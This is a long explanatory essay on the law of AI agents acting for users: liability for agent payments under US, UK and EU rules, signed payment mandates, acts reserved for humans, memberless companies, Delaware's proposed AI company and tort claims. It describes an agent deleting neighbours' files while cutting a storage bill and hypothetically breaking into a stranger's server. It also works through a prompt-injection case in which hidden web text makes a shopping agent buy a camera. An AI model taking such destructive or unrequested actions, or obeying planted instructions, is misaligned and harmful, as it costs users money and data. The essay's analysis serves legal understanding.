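To pay by card, the agent enters the card details on the shop's checkout page or picks a card that Maria saved there. The shop, rather than the agent, sends the payment request through its own bank and a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer, which is the bank that gave Maria the card. The issuer's computer checks that the card is valid, that there is enough money or credit, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. The issuer may also ask for more proof, such as a code sent to her phone. If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside, and the shop usually collects it within a few days.

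Until then the shop can cancel the payment. Afterwards Maria needs either a refund from the shop or a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank under the network's rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from an American trade group for retail banks, notes that the big card networks protect cardholders more than federal law requires. They charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments and give them extra chargeback rights, which they fund from the fees that shops pay.

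To make a bank transfer, the agent logs in to Maria's account and instructs her bank directly. The bank checks the login, any security code and the balance. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and the bank generally can't recover the money unless the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates.

Cryptocurrency payments are even harder to recover, because no bank can reverse them. *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by AI agents (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a protocol for such payments called x402. An agent asks a server for data, the server replies with a demand for payment, and the agent pays and asks again, without anyone approving the payment. The survey also cites a claim that agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow (a third party holding the money until delivery) or any verification, but nobody has audited the figure.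 The bankers' association worries that agents will choose such systems because they are cheaper than cards, and that consumers will lose the protections that cards carry. The concern is reasonable, although banks have an interest in raising it because they earn money from cards.

### Regulation E and the "furnished" card

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, determine who bears the loss when money leaves a consumer's bank account without permission. They cover debit cards and most electronic transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule with an official commentary and defines the important terms in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

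A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If it can't, the Consumer Bankers Association explains, the consumer loses at most $50 when she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 when she reports it within 60 days. If she reports it later, there is no cap on her liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. She owes nothing unless the bank has met certain conditions. For instance, it must have told her about her liability and whom to notify, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

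However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was initiated "by a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer. An access device is a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". The commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who is given a card and exceeds the authority that came with it. The consumer is "fully liable" for that person's transfers until she tells the bank they are no longer authorised. In July 2026, the eCFR, the online federal code, had the same exception in a parallel version of the rule.

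If Maria lends her brother her debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, she bears the loss. If she lends the card to an AI agent, the question is whether she has furnished it to a "person".

The rule defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and its examples of organisations include corporations, trusts and partnerships. A program is neither, so giving a card to a program does not, by itself, trigger the exception. This is of limited help to Maria, because an unauthorised transfer must also be initiated by a person other than the consumer, and the program can't be that person either. The candidates are Maria, the company that runs the agent, and anyone who tricked the agent.

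Lawyers disagree about whether users or their banks are responsible for payments an agent makes. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the matter "largely settled". It says that users who hand over credentials, to a human or an AI, are responsible for what follows unless the bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedures. That seems too confident, given how the rule defines a person. The bankers' association leaves the question open, although its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer. Another firm's article, Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warns that banks may have to cover losses from agents' mistakes, because the "errors" they can be liable for include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But it is hard to call a transfer incorrect when it sends a shop the exact price of what the agent ordered.

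US federal regulators and most state regulators had not issued specific guidance on payments by AI agents as of January 2026, according to the bankers' association.

### A $1,900 camera

Suppose Maria, now shopping for herself, gives an agent her personal debit card. She asks it to find a vacuum cleaner and tells it to "keep purchases under $2,000". One of the web pages it reads contains hidden instructions for shopping agents to buy a camera, and the agent buys one for $1,900. Maria notices the next day and tells her bank. She sends the camera back unopened, but the seller refuses to refund her.

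The purchase was under her limit, but the agent had no actual authority to make it, because she had asked only for a vacuum cleaner.

**Maria made the payment herself.** On this reading, the agent is her tool, as in the law of automated contracts, and she initiated the payment by setting the agent to work. The payment is not unauthorised, because no other person initiated it. She bears the $1,900 loss and can pursue only the seller or whoever planted the text. Her bank might still try a chargeback, but probably not for fraud.

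Maria could argue that whoever wrote the hidden text made the payment without her authority by steering her agent, much as a thief might have done with her card number. If she was right, she would lose at most $50, because she reported the payment within two days, and the bank would have to cover the other $1,850. Under the card networks' own rules, she might lose nothing. The bank could then try to recover the money from the shop, which often bears the loss when an online card payment is fraudulent.

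The commentary gives this argument some support, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But the attacker never had Maria's card and only influenced a program that did. The argument also fails if Maria benefits from the purchase, so she should not start using the camera. Using it might also ratify the purchase.

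**The company that runs the agent made the payment.** A company is an organisation and therefore a person. If Maria saved her card with the company and the agent works on its computers, she has arguably furnished the card to the company. If so, she bears the full $1,900, and would also bear a $2,500 purchase that broke her limit. Her right to tell the bank to stop the agent's payments is hard to use if she and the agent share a card. The bank can't tell which payments are the agent's, so it may have to cancel the card. A separate card number for the agent would avoid this.

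| Who initiated the payment | Maria's loss | Her bank's loss, before any recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, using the agent as a tool | $1,900 | Nothing |
| The attacker, without authority | Up to $50 | At least $1,850 |
| The company to which she furnished the card | $1,900 | Nothing |

The reading based on furnishing probably fits the text best when the agent's maker runs it in the cloud with the card on file. If Maria runs the software on her own laptop and no company ever holds the card, the tool reading is more natural. Either way she loses $1,900. Under a consumer protection rule from 1978, she gets $1,850 back if a criminal copies her card number but perhaps nothing if he tricks her software into using it, which is odd.

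The result could be different if the rule covers the agent's maker. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a "financial institution" includes any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that gave Maria its own payment card or wallet login might therefore owe her some of the same duties as a bank. It probably would not if its agent only used the debit card she already had.

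### Credit cards and business accounts

Maria would be in a somewhat better position with a personal credit card. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits her loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the issuer must prove that the use was authorised. Use is authorised if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent acting outside its instructions. But the Act also lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Since Maria sent the camera back, she may be able to do this even if the payment was authorised. She would also be disputing a bill instead of trying to recover money that had already left her account, as she must with a debit card.

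A cardholder can lose protection against unauthorised charges by benefiting from an arrangement that lets someone else use the account. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone be a second user on his account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorised use, even if someone other than that user had made the charges.

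Regulation E does not cover Maria's firm because it applies only to accounts that a person opens primarily for personal, family or household purposes. Most transfers from a business account fall under the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the Code, the firm generally bears the loss from a payment it never approved if it had agreed with the bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid the loss by showing that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. A firm that gave its banking login to an agent would struggle to show this.

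Business credit cards get more protection because Regulation Z's $50 limit also applies to them. An issuer can agree on different terms with an organisation that has at least ten employee cards, but Maria's six-person firm is too small for that.

### The British and European rules

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and PSD2, the EU directive they were based on, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in looking after her credentials. A record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she consented.

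These rules have no equivalent of the American exception for a furnished card, so a dispute about the camera would go differently. Maria's bank would argue that she had consented to whatever the agent bought within her limit, or that giving it her credentials was grossly negligent. She would reply that she had consented only to a vacuum cleaner, and that using a popular product as its maker intended is not gross negligence. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers it unclear who is liable when such a payment goes wrong.

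British and EU banks must also apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments. This requires at least two independent proofs from three categories: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is (Freshfields, 2026). An agent that has Maria's password and can read the code sent to her phone can satisfy the first two without her. It can't supply her fingerprint, but she then has to be present for every payment that requires one.

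British banks can ask larger business customers to give up several of these protections, but a six-person firm usually keeps them because it counts as a micro-enterprise.

British authorities are reconsidering the payment rules. Payment Expert (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment firms, committed to considering "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". The same month, the competition regulator confirmed that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In July the UK government acknowledged in *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026) that the payment rules predate AI, and asked whether those on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed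 on 6 October.

The EU is close to replacing PSD2, but the reform mostly addresses fraud by humans. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and the main refund rules would probably apply between November 2028 and January 2029. They include a new right to a full refund when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the bank would have to prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Even under the new right, Maria would not get a refund for the camera, because nobody impersonated her bank.

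### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are trying to prevent some of these disputes by recording the user's permission in a form that others can check. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. AP2 records the permission in a mandate, a digital document that the user signs with a secret key, usually stored in her phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing the document afterwards makes the signature invalid.

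If Maria is present for the purchase, AP2 as Google announced it works roughly like this:

1. Her agent finds a vacuum cleaner and asks the shop to prepare a basket.
2. The shop signs the basket, promising to supply those goods at that price.
3. Maria's phone shows her the basket. She approves it with her fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs a *cart mandate*.
4. The shop checks that her signature covers the basket it offered.
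5. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The issuer then approves or declines the payment as usual.

If a user wants an agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. The mandate describes what she wants, sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and includes the agent's restatement of her request so that she can correct any misunderstanding. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it can complete the purchase without her. If the shop doubts that the offer fits the mandate, it can ask her to come back and confirm.

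Visa's scheme and the one OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025 rely more on the companies between the buyer and the shop. Visa gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number, and the user confirms her identity and sets spending instructions. Under a related protocol, the agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a list of approved agents. OpenAI and Stripe designed their Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. The user presses a button to confirm the order, and Stripe issues a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount.

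| Scheme | What the user does | What the shop can verify | What the records can prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Signs the basket, or signs conditions in advance | Her signature and whether the purchase fits its terms | What she signed, and what the shop promised |
| Visa | Confirms her identity and sets instructions for the agent | That the request comes from an agent Visa has approved | Which agent acted, and whether the payment fitted the instructions Visa holds |
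| OpenAI and Stripe | Confirms the order in ChatGPT | That the token is valid for this shop and amount | That a token was issued for the order, with OpenAI's records as evidence of the confirmation |

AP2's main advantage is that the user's signature can be checked without trusting the company that runs the agent. Its benefit depends on adoption, though, and in early 2026 Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

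### Permission and the user's wishes

A valid mandate proves that the user gave permission, but not that the purchase was what she wanted. If Maria had signed an intent mandate for "purchases under $2,000", the camera would have satisfied it. Her signature might even hurt her case, because the bank could use it as evidence that she authorised the payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper by executives of a company that sells authorisation software, acknowledges that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose it was given.

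Defenders of mandates can reply that a paper signature doesn't prove the signer wanted the goods either, and that the remedy is to sign something more specific. A mandate for one returnable vacuum cleaner under $2,000 would have excluded the camera before payment. A cart mandate is better still, since Maria would have seen the camera on her phone and could have refused to sign. Blackburn and colleagues similarly propose that a person must approve the exact transaction when a payment falls outside an agent's agreed limits, and that any later change to the payee or amount invalidates the approval.

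This reply is convincing when the user approves each basket, but weaker when she signs conditions in advance so that the agent can buy things while she is asleep or away. If the hidden text had promoted a bad $1,900 vacuum cleaner, the purchase would have met even the narrower mandate. Maria could add conditions about brands, shops and reviews, but at some point choosing the vacuum cleaner herself would be easier.

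*When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, places these cases between authorised and unauthorised payments. The firm argues that users would not trust agents if they had to bear the loss from every technically permitted payment, but that useful services might become too expensive to offer if providers had to pay for every unexpected result. Ashfords thinks the outcome should depend on the quality of the permissions and safeguards and on how each party behaved. It also wants providers to keep a record of the information an agent relied on. In Maria's case, such a record could preserve the page with the hidden text, which is the best evidence she could have that someone else caused the purchase.

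## Acts that the law reserves for a human being or a legal person

The law lets people sign contracts and make payments through software, but it restricts who can perform some other acts. A director of a Delaware corporation has to be a human being, for example, and a doctor has to hold a licence. An AI agent with the right login can often complete the step anyway, but the result may be valid, without legal effect or criminal, depending on what the rule requires.

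### Status and identity

Some rules depend on legal status. Only a legal person can own property, so when Maria's agent buys a laptop for work, the purchase is valid and the laptop belongs to her firm. Delaware's General Corporation Law is stricter about directors, who must be natural persons, meaning human beings. If Maria's firm were a Delaware corporation and its minutes named the agent as a director, the appointment would have no legal effect. The agent could still draft the board's resolutions and sign them through her account, although a director who leaves everything to a program may breach her own duties.

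Under federal rules, an American bank must generally get an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them, and then verify their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual who controls it. An AI agent is not an individual, so the company can't name it as a beneficial owner.

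Maria's agent could fill in most of an online application for a bank account from documents in her mailbox, and might need her only if the bank asked for a live picture of her face. If she had asked for the account, it would be valid and in her name. Otherwise the application would be false, and anyone who knowingly arranged it could be guilty of fraud.

### Presence

A notary confirms that a particular person signed a document or swore that it was true. Pennsylvania's notary statute requires that person to appear before the notary, either in person or by video. An agent can book the appointment, upload a deed and start the video call, but the person signing the deed has to be on the call. If a program imitated the signer's face and voice and deceived the notary, the notary's certificate would be false, a court could refuse to enforce the deed, and whoever set up the imitation would probably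 have committed a crime.

An oath makes a witness answerable for her testimony, because prosecutors can charge her if she lies but can't charge a program. Voters must appear in person at a polling station, but many places also accept a postal ballot in a signed envelope, and no official sees the voter sign the envelope.

### Judgement and knowledge

Other rules require a signature because the signer is supposed to consider certain things before signing. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper filed in a federal civil case, or the party must sign it personally if they have no lawyer. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The rules treat a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account as signed if the lawyer authorised it and their name is in the signature block.

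An agent with a lawyer's login can file a brief while the lawyer is asleep. If the lawyer told it to file the brief, the signature is his, and the court can punish him for any invented cases in it, even if he never read it. If he didn't, the brief has no valid signature, and the court must strike it unless he promptly signs it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that they have reviewed its financial reports. An agent can put their names on the certificate, but the certificate is false unless the executives have reviewed the report themselves. The Act's criminal penalties apply to executives who know that a report doesn't meet the Act's requirements, so an executive who never read the report may be harder to convict.

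A federal tax return includes a declaration under penalties of perjury, and the tax code treats a name on a return as evidence that the named individual signed it, unless someone proves otherwise. If Maria's agent files her return through her tax software, the tax authority will probably assume that she filed it herself. She owes the tax either way. But she commits the related felony only if she wilfully signed a return that she did not believe was true, and she may have had no belief about a return she never saw. Rules of this kind rest on the assumption that the signer has read the document, but an agent can sign for someone who has not.

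### Licences

New York's Education Law allows only licensed or otherwise authorised people to practise medicine, and makes unlicensed practice a felony. In California, practising law without a licence is a misdemeanour. An agent logged in to a doctor's account may be able to send a prescription that looks valid to the pharmacy. If the doctor chose the drug and the agent only typed the order, the doctor arguably prescribed it. If the agent chose the drug and no doctor reviewed the choice, the prescription carries the doctor's name although no doctor made the decision, and the doctor could face discipline or a more serious penalty.

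Some legislatures have started to mention AI in these rules. Tennessee's governor signed a bill in 2026 that prohibits AI from representing itself as a mental health professional, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

### Checks made once and checks repeated

When an agent already has a person's credentials, how often someone checks that a legal requirement is met matters more than what the requirement is. A bank verifies a person's identity when they open an account, but afterwards its computers mostly check the login, which the agent has. A notary has to see the person again for every deed.

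| Act | When a human has to take part | What the agent can do without her |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | Once, for the identity check | Move money afterwards, for as long as the login works |
| Forming a company | Once, to set it up, with occasional filings later | Trade in the company's name |
| Filing in a federal court | The law requires the lawyer's judgement each time, but the system checks only his login | File papers that the lawyer may have to answer for |
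| Notarising a deed | Every time | Prepare the next deed, but not complete it |
| Prescribing a controlled drug online in the US | Every time the doctor signs, with two separate proofs of identity | Draft the prescription |

Banks monitor accounts for suspicious payments and may ask a customer to prove her identity again. But they usually ask because something looks unusual, so an agent that pays the same suppliers every month may never trigger a second check.

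Repeating a check also helps only if the agent can't pass it alone. The federal rules on controlled drugs deal with this by forbidding doctors to share their passwords or security devices. If a service sends a code to the mailbox that Maria shares with her agent, the agent can enter it without her, however often the service requires one.

In April 2026, Bank of Bots, an American start-up that offers accounts and credit to AI agents, claimed to have made the first loan to one. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received digital dollars in a wallet. Its human operator, whom The Paypers does not name, had completed the one-time identity check. The company's chief executive, Adam Wininger, said that a machine now had its own financial identity, credit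 score and credit line.

That description is legally overstated, because if anyone owes the lender money, it is presumably the operator. But if the company's account is accurate, the operator was not involved when the money was borrowed, and the agent was also supposed to manage the repayments.

The same confusion can arise at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the shop's manager, an AI agent named Luna, sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees. An employer has to be a legal person, so the people Luna hires must work for the person or company that owns the shop.

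### A company with no members

An agent can borrow authority for longest from a company, because a company can outlast any human being. Could someone set up a company for an agent and then leave it?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks so. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. The scheme works roughly like this:

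1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular program determines.
3. The person transfers money, accounts or other property to the company.
4. The person withdraws, and under the agreement the company continues with no members.

The company is already a legal person, and its agreement turns the program's outputs into company decisions without making the program a legal person. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argues that under current law an enforceable agreement can already give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. For instance, a contract might provide that the company will buy a server whenever the program outputs "buy".

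The fourth step is the weakest. Under the uniform LLC act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Delaware's LLC statute also dissolves a company that has no members unless someone acts to continue it. A court could decide that legislators never meant to let an operating agreement keep a company in existence without any members.

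Bayern proposes a way around this. The founder sets up two LLCs and puts the same program in charge of both. She makes each company a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so a rule about memberless companies does not apply. Some scholars who reject the memberless LLC accept that this version might work.

Bayern (2019) also doubts that the number of members matters much. He compares a company with no members to one with thousands who can act only unanimously, and asks whether there is any real difference. There may be very little difference in control of the company. But a company with no members has nobody whom a court can question, or who can ask a court for help if the program starts giving away the company's money.

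Another objection is that judges would find some way to stop the scheme because it is too far from legal experience, because they fear robots, or because the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects this prediction. He may be right that these general concerns would not lead courts to intervene, but a judge who wanted to stop a particular company could use the rule on dissolution instead.

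A memberless company would also face practical difficulties with registries and banks. It would have to pay fees and file documents from time to time, and a bank would want to know which individual controls it, which the company could not truthfully answer. But if the founder opened the account before withdrawing from the company, the bank has already asked, and the program can keep using the login until the bank checks again. The company might also avoid banks altogether. Bayern's original argument began with Bitcoin, which lets software hold and spend money without a bank.

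*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) credits Bayern with showing that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC, and treats this possibility as a threat. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that humans control, presumably because prison does not deter a program. The algorithm could also hide behind the company's identity while it traded and accumulated wealth.

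LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that companies can quickly move to another legal system. If so, closing the gap in one state's LLC statute would not be enough to prevent algorithms from controlling companies. Bayern similarly points to the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run. If one state allowed autonomous companies, they could probably operate in the others.

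LoPucki's argument about crime holds only if the algorithm can run a criminal business at a profit, which depends on technology, not company law. A criminal who wants to hide can already use a shell company with a paid human nominee, and an agent could do the same by hiring someone to sign.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware officials have proposed letting AI agents openly manage companies. The state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the proposal in July 2026 with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai sells AI legal services. In their Fortune article, they present the new form of company as a way to make an agent's conduct visible and traceable. Nay had also co-written a 2023 paper in Science, which argued that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI from running a company (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*).

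The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the AIC and have the power to conduct its business. The AIC would own the property and could sue and be sued. The agent would count as a "person" only where the bill refers to the manager, which falls short of the legal personhood that some reports describe.

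The draft requires an AIC to have exactly one member, which can be an individual or certain kinds of Delaware company, but not another AIC. During the trial period only companies and other entities could apply, so Maria could not take part in her own name. The AIC and its member would have to give their registered agent the name and contact details of an individual who acts for the member, even if the member is an ordinary LLC, where Bayern's puzzle might otherwise seem to arise again.

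The member would sign most official filings, and whoever signs one affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The draft also lets "an agent" sign on the member's behalf, but does not make clear whether that agent could be software. Letting software sign would defeat much of the purpose of the perjury clause.

Unlike existing law, the bill would presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains "or can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" of the agent. This avoids the problem of the tax return that nobody read, but the presumption might also cover many facts that a language model could have derived but never did.

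The most relevant provisions cover what happens when an AIC loses its only member. An individual stops being the member if she dies, if a court appoints a guardian for her, or if a court finds that she can't perform her duties. The AIC then has no member and is dissolved. Her legal representative may wind it up, and meanwhile it can keep trading for a reasonable time. Somebody still has to learn of the death and act on it, because the rule doesn't cancel the agent's logins. A living member who pays no attention remains the member.

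The proposal has critics. James Comer, who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to ask for the state's documents (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). He worries that the AIC could protect investors from responsibility for harm. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" (WHYY, *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*). Quinn reported that the bill had not been introduced by 19 November. At the end of the month it was still waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027 (Fasken, *AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026).

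### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other states are moving instead to rule out legal personhood for AI. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to do so since 2022, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a September 2026 opinion article in AI Frontiers. By then, four had become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). Tennessee's bill passed 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House. It excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki.

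Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. Neither state was among the four with a law by September.

Missouri's bills differ in how much they would prohibit. One, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*, would only stop government bodies from recognising AI, rivers, plants or the weather as legal persons. Another would also prevent an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Didonna (2026) reported in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that a Senate version, which a committee heard in March, would add a ban on owning property, including land and digital assets. None had become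 law by September.

These measures change very little for an agent that uses a human being's accounts. According to AI Frontiers, they also change little for AI systems in general, which have no legal rights to lose, and their main effect is to prevent judges from recognising any in future. If Missouri passed the property ban, Maria's agent could still buy laptops for the firm, because the firm would own them.

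The ban on AI holding company office could have more effect, because it would conflict with a scheme like Delaware's. If a Delaware AIC did business in Missouri, a court there would have to choose between the usual rule, that the law of a company's home state governs its management, and Missouri's own policy against AI managers. According to AI Frontiers, the four enacted laws don't address whether non-persons may run companies.

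Even a ban on AI managers would mostly catch companies that are open about having one. Maria could keep the title of manager, give the agent her logins and let it act without her approval. A court might decide that the agent was serving in a "similar role", which the Missouri bill also prohibits, but someone would first have to notice that she was no longer doing the job.

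## Who is liable when the agent does harm

As a favour, Maria lets two neighbours keep files in her firm's cloud storage. Tom, who is retired, stores the only copies of his family photographs there, and the bakery next door stores its order book. One evening Maria tells her AI agent to cut the firm's cloud bill and goes home. The agent permanently deletes both folders, along with some old files of her own.

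Neither neighbour has a contract with Maria, so they have to rely on tort law, the rules for when someone who causes harm must pay for it. They can't collect anything from the agent.

### The possible payers

Liability can be hard to assign because several companies may have contributed to the loss. At PocketOS, for example, the agent, the model and the cloud service came from three companies. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem", an older term.

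| Possible payer | Ground for a claim | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| The user, Maria | Negligence in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent | Showing that a careful person would have foreseen the harm and prevented it |
| The employer, her firm | Vicarious liability for a careless employee, or for the agent by analogy | The agent is not an employee |
| The company that runs the agent | Product liability for a bad design or a missing warning, or negligence | Proving the defect, and in America that software is a product at all |
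| The model's developer | The same, for a defective component | The fault may lie in how another company used the model |
| The platform, here the cloud provider | Negligence, for instance in letting one command destroy data at once | It obeyed a valid command from its customer's account |

The claim against Maria is the most straightforward. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for harm caused by their own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" a human agent. Kolt suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Maria gave her agent permission to delete every folder, kept no backup, and did not tell it which files belonged to other people.

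Maria is liable only if the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user can foresee the ordinary steps of a task, such as opening the mail program to send an email, but perhaps not everything else an agent does. Deleting files is an ordinary way to cut a storage bill, so she would probably lose on this point. She would have a better defence if the agent had saved money by breaking into a stranger's server and moving her files there. That defence will weaken as such incidents become widely known.

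The bakery may have trouble winning a negligence claim even if Maria was careless. American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, and they have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

If one of Maria's employees had given the agent its instructions, the firm would be vicariously liable for that employee's carelessness at work. Holding the firm liable is harder when every human was careful. A firm is liable for the harm when a human assistant carelessly deletes a neighbour's photographs, even if it chose and supervised him well. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

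Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the employee analogy to what he calls autonomous drift, when the agent departs from its task. Employers are generally liable for an employee's small detours but not for a "frolic", in which he pursues business of his own. Deleting the wrong folder looks like a detour. Breaking into a stranger's server might be a frolic, but the analogy fails there because a program can't be held personally liable as a human employee would be. Yao also applies strict product liability to drift, which could put the loss on the agent's maker.

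*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes how liability under current tort law shifts between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a contract will probably be liable for its errors, whereas liability for a fully autonomous system depends on what the manufacturer could foresee. Maria's case falls between these two because she set the goal and the agent chose how to achieve it.

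Some lawyers think existing law can be applied to harm caused by AI agents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability should be adapted rather than replaced, and that they work well when a court can trace an accident to something a human did or failed to do. But it also discusses a motorcyclist's claim against General Motors over a self-driving test car, in which the parties disputed whether the safety driver or the software was responsible. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions overnight could produce many such disputes.

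### California bars one defence

In California, Maria can't defend herself by saying that the agent caused the harm on its own. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts calls the law narrow but targeted.

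The bill was mostly pre-emptive. No defendant had yet won with such a defence, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316* (2025), and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then amended the bill to clarify that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

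AB 316 doesn't give Tom a new claim. He still has to prove that Maria owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his loss. Maria can argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion, or that the agent's maker was mostly to blame. It may be hard to distinguish the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent did from the argument that it acted on its own. A court will have to allow the first and reject the second, and the statute contains no guidance on how to do that.

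### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor still applies to older ones. It isn't obvious how the cut-off applies to an agent that a customer has used since 2025 but whose model the maker keeps replacing.

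A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it continues to learn. Suppose Tom and Maria live in the EU and her agent is new enough. Tom might argue that an agent for cleaning up storage should not permanently delete files without asking. He would have to prove the defect, his loss and the link between them, but the directive helps him in several ways:

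- Once he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is technically so complex that proof is excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.
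- The maker can't reduce what it owes him by pointing to Maria's carelessness, although it may be able to recover some of the money from her under national law.

The maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may remove this defence in some cases. The directive includes no exemption for products that act autonomously.

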